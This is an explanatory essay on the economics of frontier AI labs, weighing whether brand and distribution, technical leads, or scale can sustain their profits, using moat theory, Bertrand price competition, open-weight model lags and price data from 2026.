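# Will Brand and Distribution Keep Frontier AI Labs Profitable?

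## What is being claimed, and what would count as a lasting advantage?

Frontier AI labs are companies that train AI models at or near the best available level. The best known are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. They spend heavily on each new model, and a rival usually has something about as good within months, so investors have reason to wonder whether the labs will earn the money back. One reply is that consulting, audit and law firms own no secret technology and still earn good profits, because clients trust their names and the firms already have access to those clients. Perhaps the labs can do the same. Judging that idea requires a definition of a lasting advantage, since many profitable companies don't have one.

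### What the labs sell, and what it costs them

A trained model is a very large set of numbers that a computer uses to turn a request into a reply. Labs charge for access to it in several ways. Software developers connect their programs to the model through an API (a standard way for one program to call another) and pay by the token, a unit of text averaging about three quarters of an English word. Individuals use a free app or pay a monthly subscription. Employers buy accounts for their staff or negotiate larger contracts. Some also pay for forward-deployed engineers, who are the supplier's staff but work inside the customer's organisation to build and integrate the system.

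The mix of revenue varies a good deal between labs. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), wrote in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* that the company earns money from consumer and workplace subscriptions, metered API access, and advertising and shopping in its free version. According to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), more than 1 billion people were using ChatGPT each week by the end of August, and its advertising had reached a run-rate revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by twelve) of $1 billion. Anthropic sells mostly to businesses. According to *How Anthropic makes money*, an interview from the investment-research firm Morningstar, they brought in roughly 80% of its revenue, and by April 2026 more than 1,000 of them were spending over $1 million a year. Rolfes, the analyst in that interview, warned that outsiders could not tell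 whether this income would last. The worry is reasonable, since a customer that pays by the token can halve its spending next month without cancelling anything.

These products all involve two kinds of cost, training and inference. The lab pays to train a model before the first sale, and that cost is the same however many people use it. The cost of inference, which means running the finished model to answer requests, grows with every request. A lab can charge well above its inference cost and still lose money, because it must soon train a successor. In *AI eats the world*, the technology analyst Benedict Evans (2026) puts the interval between frontier models at six to nine months. OpenAI trains on premium machines and serves high-volume work on cheaper ones, Friar wrote. Outsiders can seldom separate the two costs. For example, the research firm Sacra points out that Anthropic's published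 figure for computing includes spending beyond serving customers.

### Why a profit is not a moat

A company's cost of capital is the return its investors require for giving up what they could have earned elsewhere at similar risk. It is a weighted average of the interest that lenders charge and the return that shareholders expect. *What is an Economic Moat?* (Coffina, 2014) illustrates this with a child's lemonade stand. James raises £100, half from his mother at 5% interest and half from his father, who expects 10%, so his cost of capital is 7.5%. On the first day he earns £10, a return of 10%. Then his sister sets up next door with the same backing, and each of them earns £6. James still makes a profit, but it is less than the £7.50 his parents require, and nothing about the stand would keep out another competitor.

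At the scale of a frontier lab the sums look like this. A firm invests $100 billion at a cost of capital of 10%, so it must earn $10 billion a year just to match what its investors could get elsewhere. It earns $6 billion. The accounts show a profit, and on sales of $40 billion the operating margin (the share of revenue left after running costs, including research) would be a respectable 15%. Economists subtract the cost of capital as well:

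$6 billion − (10% × $100 billion) = −$4 billion a year

That firm has no moat. A moat is an advantage that lets a company keep earning more than its cost of capital despite competition.

If it had earned $15 billion, the answer would be "perhaps", because the profit also has to last. Morningstar Magazine (2017) gives both conditions: returns above the cost of capital, and a competitive edge that stops them from fading quickly. How long the returns must last is a matter of convention. Morningstar's analysts look for at least 10 more years for a "narrow" moat and 20 for a "wide" one, according to the investment-data site GuruFocus in its account of their 2014 book. ChatGPT is four years old, so no lab can pass such a test on its record, and the argument has to be about what would keep rivals out. Coffina lists five possibilities: network effects, intangible assets such as patents and brands,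 lower costs, customers' difficulty in switching, and a market too small to be profitable for another entrant.

Labs are harder to assess than the lemonade stand because they rent much of their computing power. Friar described OpenAI's approach as "partnering rather than owning", which keeps the balance sheet light. A lab that owns little can show a high return on its own capital, but its rent includes the data-centre owners' cost of capital, often under contracts that run for years. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of future spending, most of it on computing, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anyone applying the moat test to a lab should count those commitments as well as the money it has already invested.

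### A weak claim and a strong one

People who say that brand and distribution will save the labs may mean one of two things. The weaker claim is that once models are much alike, a trusted name and a route to customers will decide which lab wins. The stronger claim is that those advantages will earn enough to pay for frontier research indefinitely.

Evans made the case for the weak form in *How will OpenAI compete?* (February 2026). About half a dozen organisations, he wrote, ship models of roughly equal ability and overtake one another every few weeks. None of them has a network effect, in which each new user makes a product more valuable to the others, as happened with Windows and Instagram. He knows of no other mechanism that would give a lab a lead others could never match, though he allows that models that keep learning from use, or data that rivals cannot get, might provide one. When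 products are that similar, an early lead in users tends to fade and competition moves to brand and distribution. His examples were Gemini and Meta AI, which were gaining share rapidly although a typical user could hardly tell them from ChatGPT. Google and Meta both had existing products to distribute them through. Claude regularly topped the standard tests but had close to zero recognition among consumers.

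Claude doesn't fit his argument well, though. Anthropic, with its unknown chatbot, took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly from businesses. Either a reputation among programmers and corporate buyers counts for as much as a household name, or those buyers could tell the models apart and chose on quality. The weak form looks much safer as a claim about consumers than about the whole market.

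The weak form also leaves open how much the winner earns. In Evans's own comparison, Microsoft used its hold on the PC in the 1990s to take the web-browser market from Netscape, whose product was hard to distinguish from Microsoft's. Distribution won, as the weak form predicts, but winning turned out not to matter much because other companies built the services that made money on the internet.

Friar came closer to the strong form when she described a cycle in which investment in computing produces better models, better models bring more customers, and "revenue funds the next wave of compute and innovation". But her cycle depends on having better models. If rivals' models are just as good, the brand and the sales channel would have to bring in the money by themselves, against Google and Meta, which own larger channels and have profits from other businesses to spend.

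Evans does not hold the strong form. In May 2025 he told a London conference that the leading labs had no moat except access to capital (Nolan, 2025, *Leading AI labs have no ‘moat’ except access to capital*). Part of his evidence was DeepSeek, a Chinese lab that had built a competitive model with around $1.6 billion and the help of openly available models. Access to capital protects OpenAI and Anthropic from start-ups but not from the companies with the most capital. By Evans's count, the four biggest cloud companies spent about $400 billion on infrastructure in 2025 and planned at least $650 billion for 2026. In June 2026 Google announced plans to raise another $80 billion, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gives as one reason Anthropic's lead could be fleeting. By February 2026 Evans was asking whether all this spending buys a lab anything more than the ability to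 compete.

### Brand is one thing and distribution another

Brand means what buyers believe about a supplier before they test the product, including trust, familiarity and reputation. Distribution means the routes by which the product reaches buyers, such as an app, a sales force, a cloud marketplace or a default setting on a phone. The two usually go together, but a company can have one without much of the other. Meta's chatbot spread through Meta's own apps after people in the technology industry had dismissed its underlying model as a fiasco. OpenAI has a famous name but had to build its routes to customers from nothing.

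They also make money in different ways. A name that people trust can support a higher price, which is why Coffina classes brands as intangible assets, with the fashion house Burberry as his example. Distribution is not on his list, so it has to work through an advantage that is, for example by making each new customer cheaper to win or by building the product so deeply into a customer's systems that leaving becomes expensive. A default placement that a rival can outbid next year will bring in users but do little to support a higher price.

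Whether distribution gives a lab a lasting advantage depends partly on who controls it. OpenAI controls the ChatGPT app and can change its prices, layout or advertising when it likes. It also reaches customers through other companies. In April 2026 its chief executive and the head of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, discussed one such product, Bedrock Managed Agents, in a joint interview with Ben Thompson of the technology newsletter *Stratechery*. This deal gives OpenAI access to customers Amazon spent twenty years acquiring. But a distributor sets the terms and may sell competing products, so the lasting advantage may belong to the distributor. Microsoft's workplace assistant, Copilot, was beginning to block Claude in large companies in November 2026, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*.

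### Four ways it could end

The possible outcomes differ mainly in where the profit comes from, and each would leave different traces in prices and customer behaviour.

| Outcome | Source of profit | Evidence that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical monopoly | One lab's models stay ahead and no rival can catch up | The gap between first and second place widens over several generations of models; the leader raises prices and keeps its customers |
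| A few rivals with healthy margins | Only a handful of firms can afford the frontier, and they avoid price wars | Labs drop out; prices stay well above cost even when computing power is plentiful |
| Reputation-based firms | Buyers pay for a supplier they trust | Customers pay more for a model no better than its rivals, and stay when it falls behind |
| Low-margin suppliers, or absorption by larger companies | Other firms' applications, or the parent's other businesses | Prices follow costs down; customers send work to the cheapest adequate model; labs sell themselves |

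Anthropic's plans lean towards the first row. According to Mowshowitz's (2026) reading of its share prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the core of its business plan is AI that improves AI, and the company states that it will lose to its rivals without it. Companies include many warnings in a prospectus, partly for legal protection, so Anthropic may not believe this as strongly as it states it. Still, the statement is hard to reconcile with the idea that a strong brand will be enough. Even if Anthropic succeeds, it might not gain a monopoly, because several labs could reach self-improving AI at about the same time.

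Evans's examples for the second row are airliners and computer chips. Neither industry has network effects, but each generation of product cost more to develop than the last, until dozens of companies had shrunk to Boeing and Airbus in airliners and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in cutting-edge chips. Frontier AI might go the same way. But having few sellers would not guarantee high margins, because some of the survivors would be companies like Google, which could sell models at cost and earn their money from products built on top.

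The reputation outcome is the easiest to confuse with something else, because customers may also stay to avoid switching costs (what they lose in money, time, data or risk by changing supplier). According to PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysts' note from before the company listed its shares, a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in six to twelve months, while switching costs do not decay that way. If so, customers may stay with a lab for years. But a customer who stays because leaving is a nuisance is not paying for the lab's name, and a rival that makes switching easy could win that customer over.

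Tunguz (2026), in *A Change in AI Strategy*, argued in October that the situation in the last row may already have arrived. Tunguz, a venture capitalist, compared the labs to airlines, with high costs, low margins and little to tell them apart, and cited prices down 41% while usage rose 50%. He still reached the weak form's conclusion, that companies should control the screen the customer looks at because distribution becomes the moat there. Evans prefers the comparison with mobile networks, a trillion-dollar industry in which other companies built the services that people use and kept most of the value. The one precedent for absorption is the rocket company SpaceX, which now owns the lab xAI. Elon Musk controlled both, so the deal is weak evidence of what an independent lab would sell for or accept.

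Different labs may well end up in different rows, and high prices in 2026 are not yet enough to tell which. According to Evans's May slides, demand for computing power was so far ahead of supply that labs could charge based on what the work was worth to the buyer, though he thought this was unlikely to last. During a shortage, even a commodity, a product so alike across sellers that buyers choose on price, can be expensive. Better evidence will come from what labs can still charge once customers who find the price too high can switch to another seller.

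## Why might the best model fail to earn lasting profits?

A lab could build the best model, charge as much as customers will pay and still not recover what it spent. The reasoning behind this worry predates computing and starts with two firms that sell the same product.

### When rivals sell the same product

In 1883, the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand described how competition can drive prices down to marginal cost, the cost of supplying one more unit. For an AI lab, this excludes training. Suppose two labs sell models that customers can't tell apart, and each has a marginal cost of $2 per million tokens. Both charge $6 and have half the customers. If one cuts its price to $5.90, it wins all the customers and doubles its sales. The other then does best by cutting its price to $5.80. The cuts continue until the price reaches $2, because at any higher price a lab can win the whole market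 by charging slightly less, and at any lower price it loses money on every sale.

The cost of training does not prevent this. Each lab has already spent that money, so a lab with no customers is better off selling at $2.10 than holding out for $6. Both labs therefore recover the cost of serving but none of the cost of training. Economists call this the Bertrand paradox because it takes only two sellers, and most people would expect two sellers to make a good profit.

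In practice, competing firms often do earn profits. A lab without spare computing power can't take on its rival's customers, so it has little reason to undercut it on price. Firms that compete for years also learn that the others will match any price cut, which can't happen in the formal model because it has only one round. But firms most often stay profitable by selling something different from what their rivals sell, which for a frontier lab usually means something better.

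### What a lead is worth while it lasts

Suppose one lab improves its model and the other, still selling at $2, does not. A customer who gets $3 more value from a million tokens of the better model will pay up to $5 for them. Above $5 the older model is the better deal. So:

highest price the leader can charge = rival's price + value of the quality gap

If the two models cost the same to run, the leader earns $3 on every million tokens, which has to pay for training. Once the rival catches up, the leader can no longer charge extra for a better model, and the price goes back to $2.

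How long the lead lasts therefore decides whether the lab makes money. Take an illustrative lab that spends $10 billion on training, sells one billion units a month (a unit being a million tokens) and earns the $3 premium on each:

- monthly premium: 1 billion × $3 = $3 billion
- lead of two months: $6 billion − $10 billion = a loss of $4 billion
- lead of six months: $18 billion − $10 billion = a profit of $8 billion

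It breaks even after about three months and ten days. The volume in the example is large but not absurd. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many companies' models, handled 27 trillion tokens a week in March 2026. The volume in the example is between eight and nine times that.

The profit in the six-month case is fragile. Rivals usually close a gap gradually, and if the premium shrank steadily from $3 to nothing over the six months, the lab would collect only $9 billion, for a loss of $1 billion. The lab also has to train a successor. If that model costs $20 billion, even six months at the full $3 premium would leave the lab $2 billion short.

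Customers also differ in how much they would pay for the better model. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) observe in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that Claude Fable 5.2, the strongest model on general sale, already isn't worth its price for many tasks. Someone sorting invoices may get no extra value from it, while a chip designer might pay many times the $3. The leading lab has to choose between charging a few customers a high price and charging many a lower one.

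### The commodity-trap argument

In *Up the Stack*, Princeton researchers Narayanan and Kapur argue that selling access to models comes unusually close to Bertrand's conditions. They call the result a commodity trap, in which competition pushes the price of inference towards its marginal cost and leaves little to repay the trillions of dollars going into data centres.

Their case rests on several features of the market. At least three labs have stayed at the frontier with models that behave alike, and customers can see this because hundreds of public tests compare them. Knowledge spreads fast between labs, so producing a token of a given quality costs them all about the same. A lab can serve the whole world from wherever its machines are, so nobody has a local territory of the kind a railway had. Prices can change at any time, and weaker but cheaper models make it hard for the leaders to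 keep them up by agreement. Moving between suppliers through an API is easy too, since routing tools let a customer send the same request to any of them. (Firms that build a supplier's product into their daily work are a different matter.)

Narayanan and Kapur contrast AI labs with Apple, which avoids competing on numbers that buyers can compare, such as processor speed, and advertises how pleasant its products are to use. Labs, by contrast, announce each model with a table of test scores.

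The two researchers also studied six capital-intensive industries: railways, electricity, telecoms, airlines, cloud computing and chip manufacturing. They found that in most of them, the firms that built the infrastructure did not keep the value it created.

- **Railways.** Britain had a speculative mania in the 1840s. In America demand at first ran ahead of capacity, and by one estimate, which counts indirect returns, railway capital earned 15% a year up to 1860. Then capacity caught up, competition squeezed margins and many of the companies went bankrupt.
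- **Fibre.** In the telecoms boom of the late 1990s, capacity grew 186,000-fold in seven years. Prices collapsed, and the companies lost about $2 trillion of market value. The businesses that later grew rich on cheap bandwidth were mostly other companies.
- **Airlines.** Net margins are typically 2–4%, often below the cost of capital, though cheap flights have benefited business of every kind.

Narayanan and Kapur report an objection from their Princeton colleague Mihir Kshirsagar, who holds that regulation was the main reason railway, electricity and telecoms companies could not keep more of the value they created. If so, those cases don't show what competition does by itself, and AI labs, whose prices are not regulated, might do better. The objection is a good one for electricity and railways. It is weaker for airlines, whose margins stayed thin after the US government stopped setting fares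 in 1978, and for the fibre crash, which looks like plain overbuilding. Governments regulated railway rates largely because a railway could exploit towns that had no other line. AI labs have no customers in that position, so even if Kshirsagar is right about the railways, competition may leave the labs little profit without any regulation.

Narayanan and Kapur concede that the history is open to dispute, and they use Bertrand's reasoning about price competition as separate support. That support is limited because it assumes that models are alike and will stay alike. Their argument is explicitly about the long run. For now, big training runs keep producing better models, and labs must keep reinvesting to stay competitive. In their account, price competition removes profits once that race slows.

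Two of the six industries avoided this outcome. Cloud companies made their service behave like software, with products that are awkward to leave, fees for moving data out and contracts that commit customers to a level of spending. TSMC got close to a monopoly in the most advanced chips. Narayanan and Kapur think a monopoly in AI is unlikely and dismiss the idea that self-improving AI will give one lab control of the market. They expect the labs to follow the cloud companies instead, by selling finished products and services rather than raw tokens. Their argument is therefore that the model alone won't sustain the labs, not that the labs will fail.

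### How close the leading models are

By late 2026 the top models were close in ability, but not identical. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests models independently, combines nine tests of coding, science, office work and general knowledge into an Intelligence Index. On 27 October Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with 57, while Google's best model had 50. Three weeks later Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra with about 62 and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon with 60 (Artificial Analysis, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*, 2026). Google's best score had risen ten points, and Opus 5.5 had fallen from first to fourth.

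The research organisation Epoch AI keeps a separate index with a different scale. Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* on 23 October that five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 166 and 169. By 11 November, Fable 5.2 had reached a record 174, giving it a five-point lead (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Epoch AI equates eight points with the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about eight months apart.

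The ranking of models also depends on the kind of work. On Kan and colleagues' test of 206 tasks in fields such as law, finance and chip design, GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall but did badly at software engineering. Artificial Analysis likewise found it ahead of Fable 5.2 in robotics and 3D design, but no better at coding than the model it replaced. Bertrand's model assumes identical products, and these differ. A customer with one demanding kind of work may have a clear favourite even when the averages are close, though customers with ordinary work mostly won't.

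### How far behind the open-weight models are

An open-weight model's trained parameters are free to download, so anyone with enough computing power can run it. That makes open-weight models the rivals most likely to be sold at cost. Several groups have estimated how far they trail the best models, with results ranging from two to ten months.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures each open model's lag as the number of days from when a closed model on sale first matched its score to when its weights became public. China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its developer, Moonshot, released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had come out. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Earlier lags at release were similar, at 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in 2024 and 130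 days for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Labs may have reached these scores privately earlier.

By other measures, the closed labs are further ahead. Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry used the score of GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, to calculate that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months in October. *How far behind are open models?*, which pools about 110 results from 17 tests, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions outsiders can't see.

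Kimi K3.1 Pro's score depended heavily on the test. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, recorded that it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis' older index, three points behind the leader and ahead of Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. Four days later Artificial Analysis moved to a new version, with 60% of the weight on private questions or answers, and Kimi's score fell to 46 while the leader stayed on 58. The most likely explanations are that developers tune their models to public tests and that the new tests involve longer and messier work. Either way, an open-weight model that appears equal to the leader may perform worse than its buyer expects. Mantell and Stewart report that when Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, open-weight models struggled even with the well-defined ones.

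The table shows how this affects the illustrative lab from earlier, assuming the lab keeps its full $3 premium until an open-weight rival catches up and then immediately loses all of it.

| Measure of the lag | Length of lead | Result for the illustrative lab |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro at release | 64 days | loss of about $3.7 billion |
| Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December | 93 days | loss of about $0.8 billion |
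| Epoch AI, average for 2026 | 4 months | profit of $2 billion |
| Barry, cybersecurity | 6–7 months | profit of $8–11 billion |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 8–10 months | profit of $14–20 billion |

The last rows make the lab's position look better than it is, because other closed labs catch up much sooner than open-weight ones do, and they can take customers too. But those rivals have their own training costs to recover, so they have less reason to sell at cost.

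### What has happened to prices

The price of AI has fallen quickly for any given level of ability and hardly at all for the best model on sale. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, collected 62 launch prices from 2020 to early 2026. In June 2020 OpenAI charged $60 per million input tokens for GPT-3. By February 2025 Google charged $0.10 for a much better model, which is a 600-fold fall. Du fitted a curve of steady decline to each part of the market:

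price after t years = starting price × e^(−λt), which halves every (ln 2)/λ years

The price of the cheapest models halved every 1.10 years, and that of the middle group every 1.55 years. For the most expensive models, the fit gave a half-life of 3.6 years, but time accounted for only 3% of the variation in their prices, so that estimate means very little.

That flagship result fits the idea that customers pay a premium for the best, but it rests on only 12 prices. Du also sorted models partly by price, putting anything above $5 per million input tokens in the top group, so a leading model that became cheap would tend to drop out of the group instead of lowering its average. GPT-5.6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6 Astra, cost $4 and would have counted as mid-range. The fits for the cheaper groups are also loose, with time accounting for 19% and 31% of the variation.

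Events in the autumn of 2026 still support the general picture. In September OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, two and a half times the price of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026). GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens on coding tasks, so the cost per task barely changed. Eleven weeks later, on 17 November, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Sol, which matched GPT-6 Astra's score on the Intelligence Index at about 15% of the cost per task. Fable 5.2, the best model in November, cost $26.54 per task, the most of the 73 models compared in Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*.

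The two leading labs have also moved their prices together. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 cost the same $10 and $50 as GPT-6 Astra. On 9 November Anthropic cut its top price to $8 and $40 (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*), and eight days later OpenAI chose the same figures for GPT-6.2 Astra. This looks more like two firms watching and matching each other's prices than the early stage of Bertrand's undercutting, because OpenAI stopped at Anthropic's new headline price instead of going below it, and had more than doubled its own in September. Such matching is legal without an agreement and can keep prices well above cost for years. The labs did compete somewhat on the price of input that the model has already processed in an earlier request. OpenAI cut its price for this input from $1.00 to $0.40 per million tokens, and Anthropic's price works out at $0.16 with the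 98% discount that Artificial Analysis lists.

The shortage of computing power that Evans described would produce the same pattern. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects the shortage to protect the labs' margins. But Narayanan and Kapur, who report that view, think the shortage will pass as companies build more data centres and learn to run models more efficiently.

Du also measured market concentration with an index that sums the squares of every firm's percentage share. A monopoly scores 10,000 and five equal firms score 2,000. The index fell from 4,558 in early 2023 to 2,086 in early 2026, while OpenAI's share fell from 65% to 34%. Du calls the market "moderately concentrated", using a cut-off of 2,500 for high concentration, but US regulators lowered that cut-off to 1,800 in 2023, so the market is still highly concentrated by the newer standard. The shares are estimates because nobody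 publishes the transactions. A concentrated market is not necessarily profitable, since in Bertrand's model two firms are enough to push prices down to cost.

### How an open-weight model can cap prices without winning customers

If an open-weight model is good enough for a job, a closed lab can charge only the cost of using that model plus whatever the closed model's extra quality is worth to the customer. Suppose a company pays a lab $40,000 a month. He et al. estimate that renting a machine to run a capable open model costs roughly $15,000 a month. If the company thinks the lab's better answers and the saved trouble are worth another $10,000, the lab can't keep the bill above $25,000 for long. The company gets the discount because it could leave, even if it never does, so the lab can lose revenue without losing market share.

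Industry analyst Patience (2026) writes in his newsletter, *Patience on AI*, that open-weight models "don't need to win market share to set the price". He and colleagues cite industry reports that DeepSeek has anchored API prices in China since early 2025, even for people who never used it. DeepSeek-V3 had performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at a twentieth of the price. In a similar case in Du's data, OpenAI was charging $15 per million input tokens for o1, its first full model trained to reason at length before answering, when DeepSeek released R1 at $0.55. Du concludes that the high price had reflected market power, since no one could profitably sell at $0.55 if reasoning were inherently expensive to supply.

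In late 2026, open-weight models seem to have capped prices in the middle of the market. Willison noted that Moonshot priced Kimi K3.1 Pro at $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. When OpenAI replaced its model with GPT-6.2 Sol in November, it kept the same price, although the new model scored 57 on the Intelligence Index against Kimi's 46. OpenAI was therefore charging no more per token than an open-weight developer for a clearly better product, perhaps because it was content to win volume. OpenAI's flagship cost four times as much, and open-weight models were too far behind it to hold its price down.

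This cap works only if someone has enough machines to run the free model. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's Kimi K3 and the rise of open-weight AI models* that Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 in July, because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Publishing the weights lets other companies supply the model, and competition between them should bring its price close to the cost of running it, but only if they have chips to spare.

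Free models also cap prices only as long as someone keeps paying to train them. Meta gave away Muse Spark Open in October and, Patience points out, makes no money directly from it. Amazon and Meta can afford free releases because they make their money elsewhere, and cheap models may even help them. Smaller developers may not be able to keep giving models away for long. If the free releases stopped, the cap would weaken with every new closed model. Even with the cap in place, labs can at first charge more for each new kind of ability. A few months after R1 undercut o1, OpenAI was able to charge $10 for o1's successor, o3.

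### Why cheaper tokens can bring in more revenue

A fall in price reduces revenue only if customers don't buy enough extra to make up for it. They may buy much more, because at a tenth of the price a company can let an AI agent read every contract it has instead of a sample. Total spending on a resource sometimes rises when it becomes cheaper to use, which economists call the Jevons paradox. Weekly volume on OpenRouter grew 68-fold, from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He and colleagues. Even if the average price had dropped by nine tenths, spending there would have grown nearly sevenfold. But OpenRouter was also winning customers over that period, so the whole market probably grew more slowly.

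Demand doesn't always respond so strongly to lower prices. In the figures Tunguz cited in October, prices fell 41% and usage rose 50%, which would reduce revenue by about 11%.

For the question of lasting profit it also matters why the price fell. The next figures are again illustrative.

| | Price per million tokens | Cost of serving them | Units sold a month | Revenue | Left to pay for training |
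|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $10.00 | $4 | 1 billion | $10 billion | $6 billion |
| Costs halve and the lab halves its price | $5.00 | $2 | 2.5 billion | $12.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| Costs halve and rivals compete the price down to just above cost | $2.20 | $2 | 8 billion | $17.6 billion | $1.6 billion |

Revenue is highest in the last row, where the lab can least afford to train another model. Du attributes nearly all of the fall in costs to better model design and software, and almost none to cheaper chips. Rivals can copy design, and DeepSeek published much of its own, so a lab can't count on keeping a cost saving to itself. By Patience's figures, Anthropic's revenue rose 45% between the second and third quarters of 2026, but growth like that is consistent with either of the lower two rows.

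## Could a technical lead or scale last after all?

Brand and distribution decide which labs stay profitable only if rivals keep catching up on quality and cost. Some analysts think rivals will stop catching up, because of training costs that few companies can afford, data from users, cheaper computing at large scale, or AI that does AI research. Any of these could keep competitors out, but they don't all protect the same firms. If only three companies can afford to train frontier models, they are safe from newcomers but can still undercut one another. A lab that even its closest rivals can't catch is much better off, because it can charge more for its better models year after year.

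### Training bills that grow with each generation

Chip manufacturing is the usual precedent. Evans cites Rock's Law, the observation that the cost of a state-of-the-art chip factory doubles every four years. According to the blogger tmychow in *The Intelligence Consolidation*, 26 companies could make 130-nanometre chips in the early 2000s. By 2020 three could make 7-nanometre chips, and now TSMC is alone at the frontier.

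Training costs have been rising faster than that. In April 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, estimated that a frontier model cost about $100 million, that models then in development would cost $1 billion, and that a 2025–2026 model would cost $5–10 billion, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). In the scenario study *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* (2026), the computing used in frontier training grows 2.5-fold each year while the hardware for it gets only 10–25% cheaper. At those rates the cost of training roughly doubles every year and would be 12 to 26 times as large after four years, compared with twice as large under Rock's Law.

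Rising costs don't by themselves reduce the number of firms in an industry, because a growing market may bring in enough money to cover them. The economist John Sutton worked out when it doesn't. According to *Endogenous Sunk Costs and Market Structure*, he wanted to explain why many manufacturing industries stayed highly concentrated as demand grew. His answer concerned sunk costs, which a firm can't recover if it leaves the market. Technology dictates some of these, such as the cost of the smallest workable factory. Firms choose others, such as spending on advertising and research, which economists call endogenous. A bigger market has room for more firms if technology dictates the cost, but if firms choose it, a bigger market makes outspending rivals more rewarding, so everyone spends more and a newcomer must spend more to compete.

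Suppose the firms in a market split its gross profit (here, profit before training costs) equally, and new firms join until one more could not pay for its training. This example ignores that extra firms would lower prices.

| Gross profit of the whole market | Number of firms if training costs each one $5 billion | Number of firms if each must spend a quarter of the market's gross profit |
|---|---|---|
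| $20 billion | 4 | 4 |
| $200 billion | 40 | 4 |

In the bottom right-hand case, the market has grown tenfold but still has four firms. Each earns $50 billion and spends $50 billion, so none is any richer. Real survivors might do somewhat better, since a market with room for 4.9 firms would have only four, which would share the extra profit. Even so, the theory is much better at explaining why an industry has few firms than why those firms would be very profitable. Survival also doesn't bring control over customers. As Evans points out, TSMC has little say over the products that other companies build with its chips.

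The evidence for Sutton's theory is good, though it comes from older industries. *Sunk Costs and Market Structure* (Sutton 2007, first published in 1991) studied 20 food and drink markets in six countries. Robinson and Chiang (1996), in *Are Sutton's Predictions Robust?*, found that most of his predictions held up. Markets where firms chose their sunk costs stayed more concentrated, and their concentration fell more slowly as they grew. In the food markets, the main chosen cost was advertising to build brands. If AI models became indistinguishable, the labs might move their spending race from research to marketing.

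Whether research spending concentrates the AI market depends on how much a firm gains by outspending the others. Times Higher Education's *Technological concentrations* explains that Sutton called this quantity "alpha" in a later book. Alpha is high if a better model wins customers of every kind, and low if most customers are content with a cheaper one. *Memory Scarcity, Open Models, and the Restructuring of the AI Industry, 2026-2030* expects AI to resemble the car market, with frontier models as the luxury cars. A minority of buyers with difficult or tightly regulated work would pay for them, while open models that cost a thousandth as much to develop would handle routine coding and drafting. The frontier labs would then have only a small part of the market from which to recover costs that double every year.

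### Is AI a natural monopoly?

Some scholars worry about a stronger form of concentration. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of producing a quantity, and Q₁ and Q₂ are the amounts two firms would make:

C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂)

If two labs each spend $1 billion to train equivalent models, one of them has duplicated the other's spending, and the lab with more customers has a lower training cost per customer. The legal scholars Tejas Narechania and Ganesh Sitaraman have argued on similar grounds that AI has the structure of a natural monopoly. The economists Korinek and Vipra, in *Concentrating Intelligence*, also find large economies of scale and examine the risk that the market tips towards one firm.

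Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reply that a fixed cost shuts rivals out only if it is large compared with the market. They estimate that training GPT-5 cost perhaps $1 billion and that serving users costs OpenAI around $5 billion a year, against 2025 revenue of more than $13 billion. A market that size can fund several training runs.

But a training run is only a small part of the fixed cost. In an August 2026 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, *Anthropic & OpenAI will have most of the world’s compute by 2028*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said labs use about 50% of their computing for research experiments, 10% for developing the models themselves and 40% for serving customers. He said the main training run for Anthropic's Mythos model used less than 200 megawatts of computing for about two months. A megawatt costs $10–15 million a year, so that run cost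 at most half a billion dollars. A lab with 2 gigawatts, which OpenAI had at the start of 2026, would spend $10–15 billion a year on experiments.

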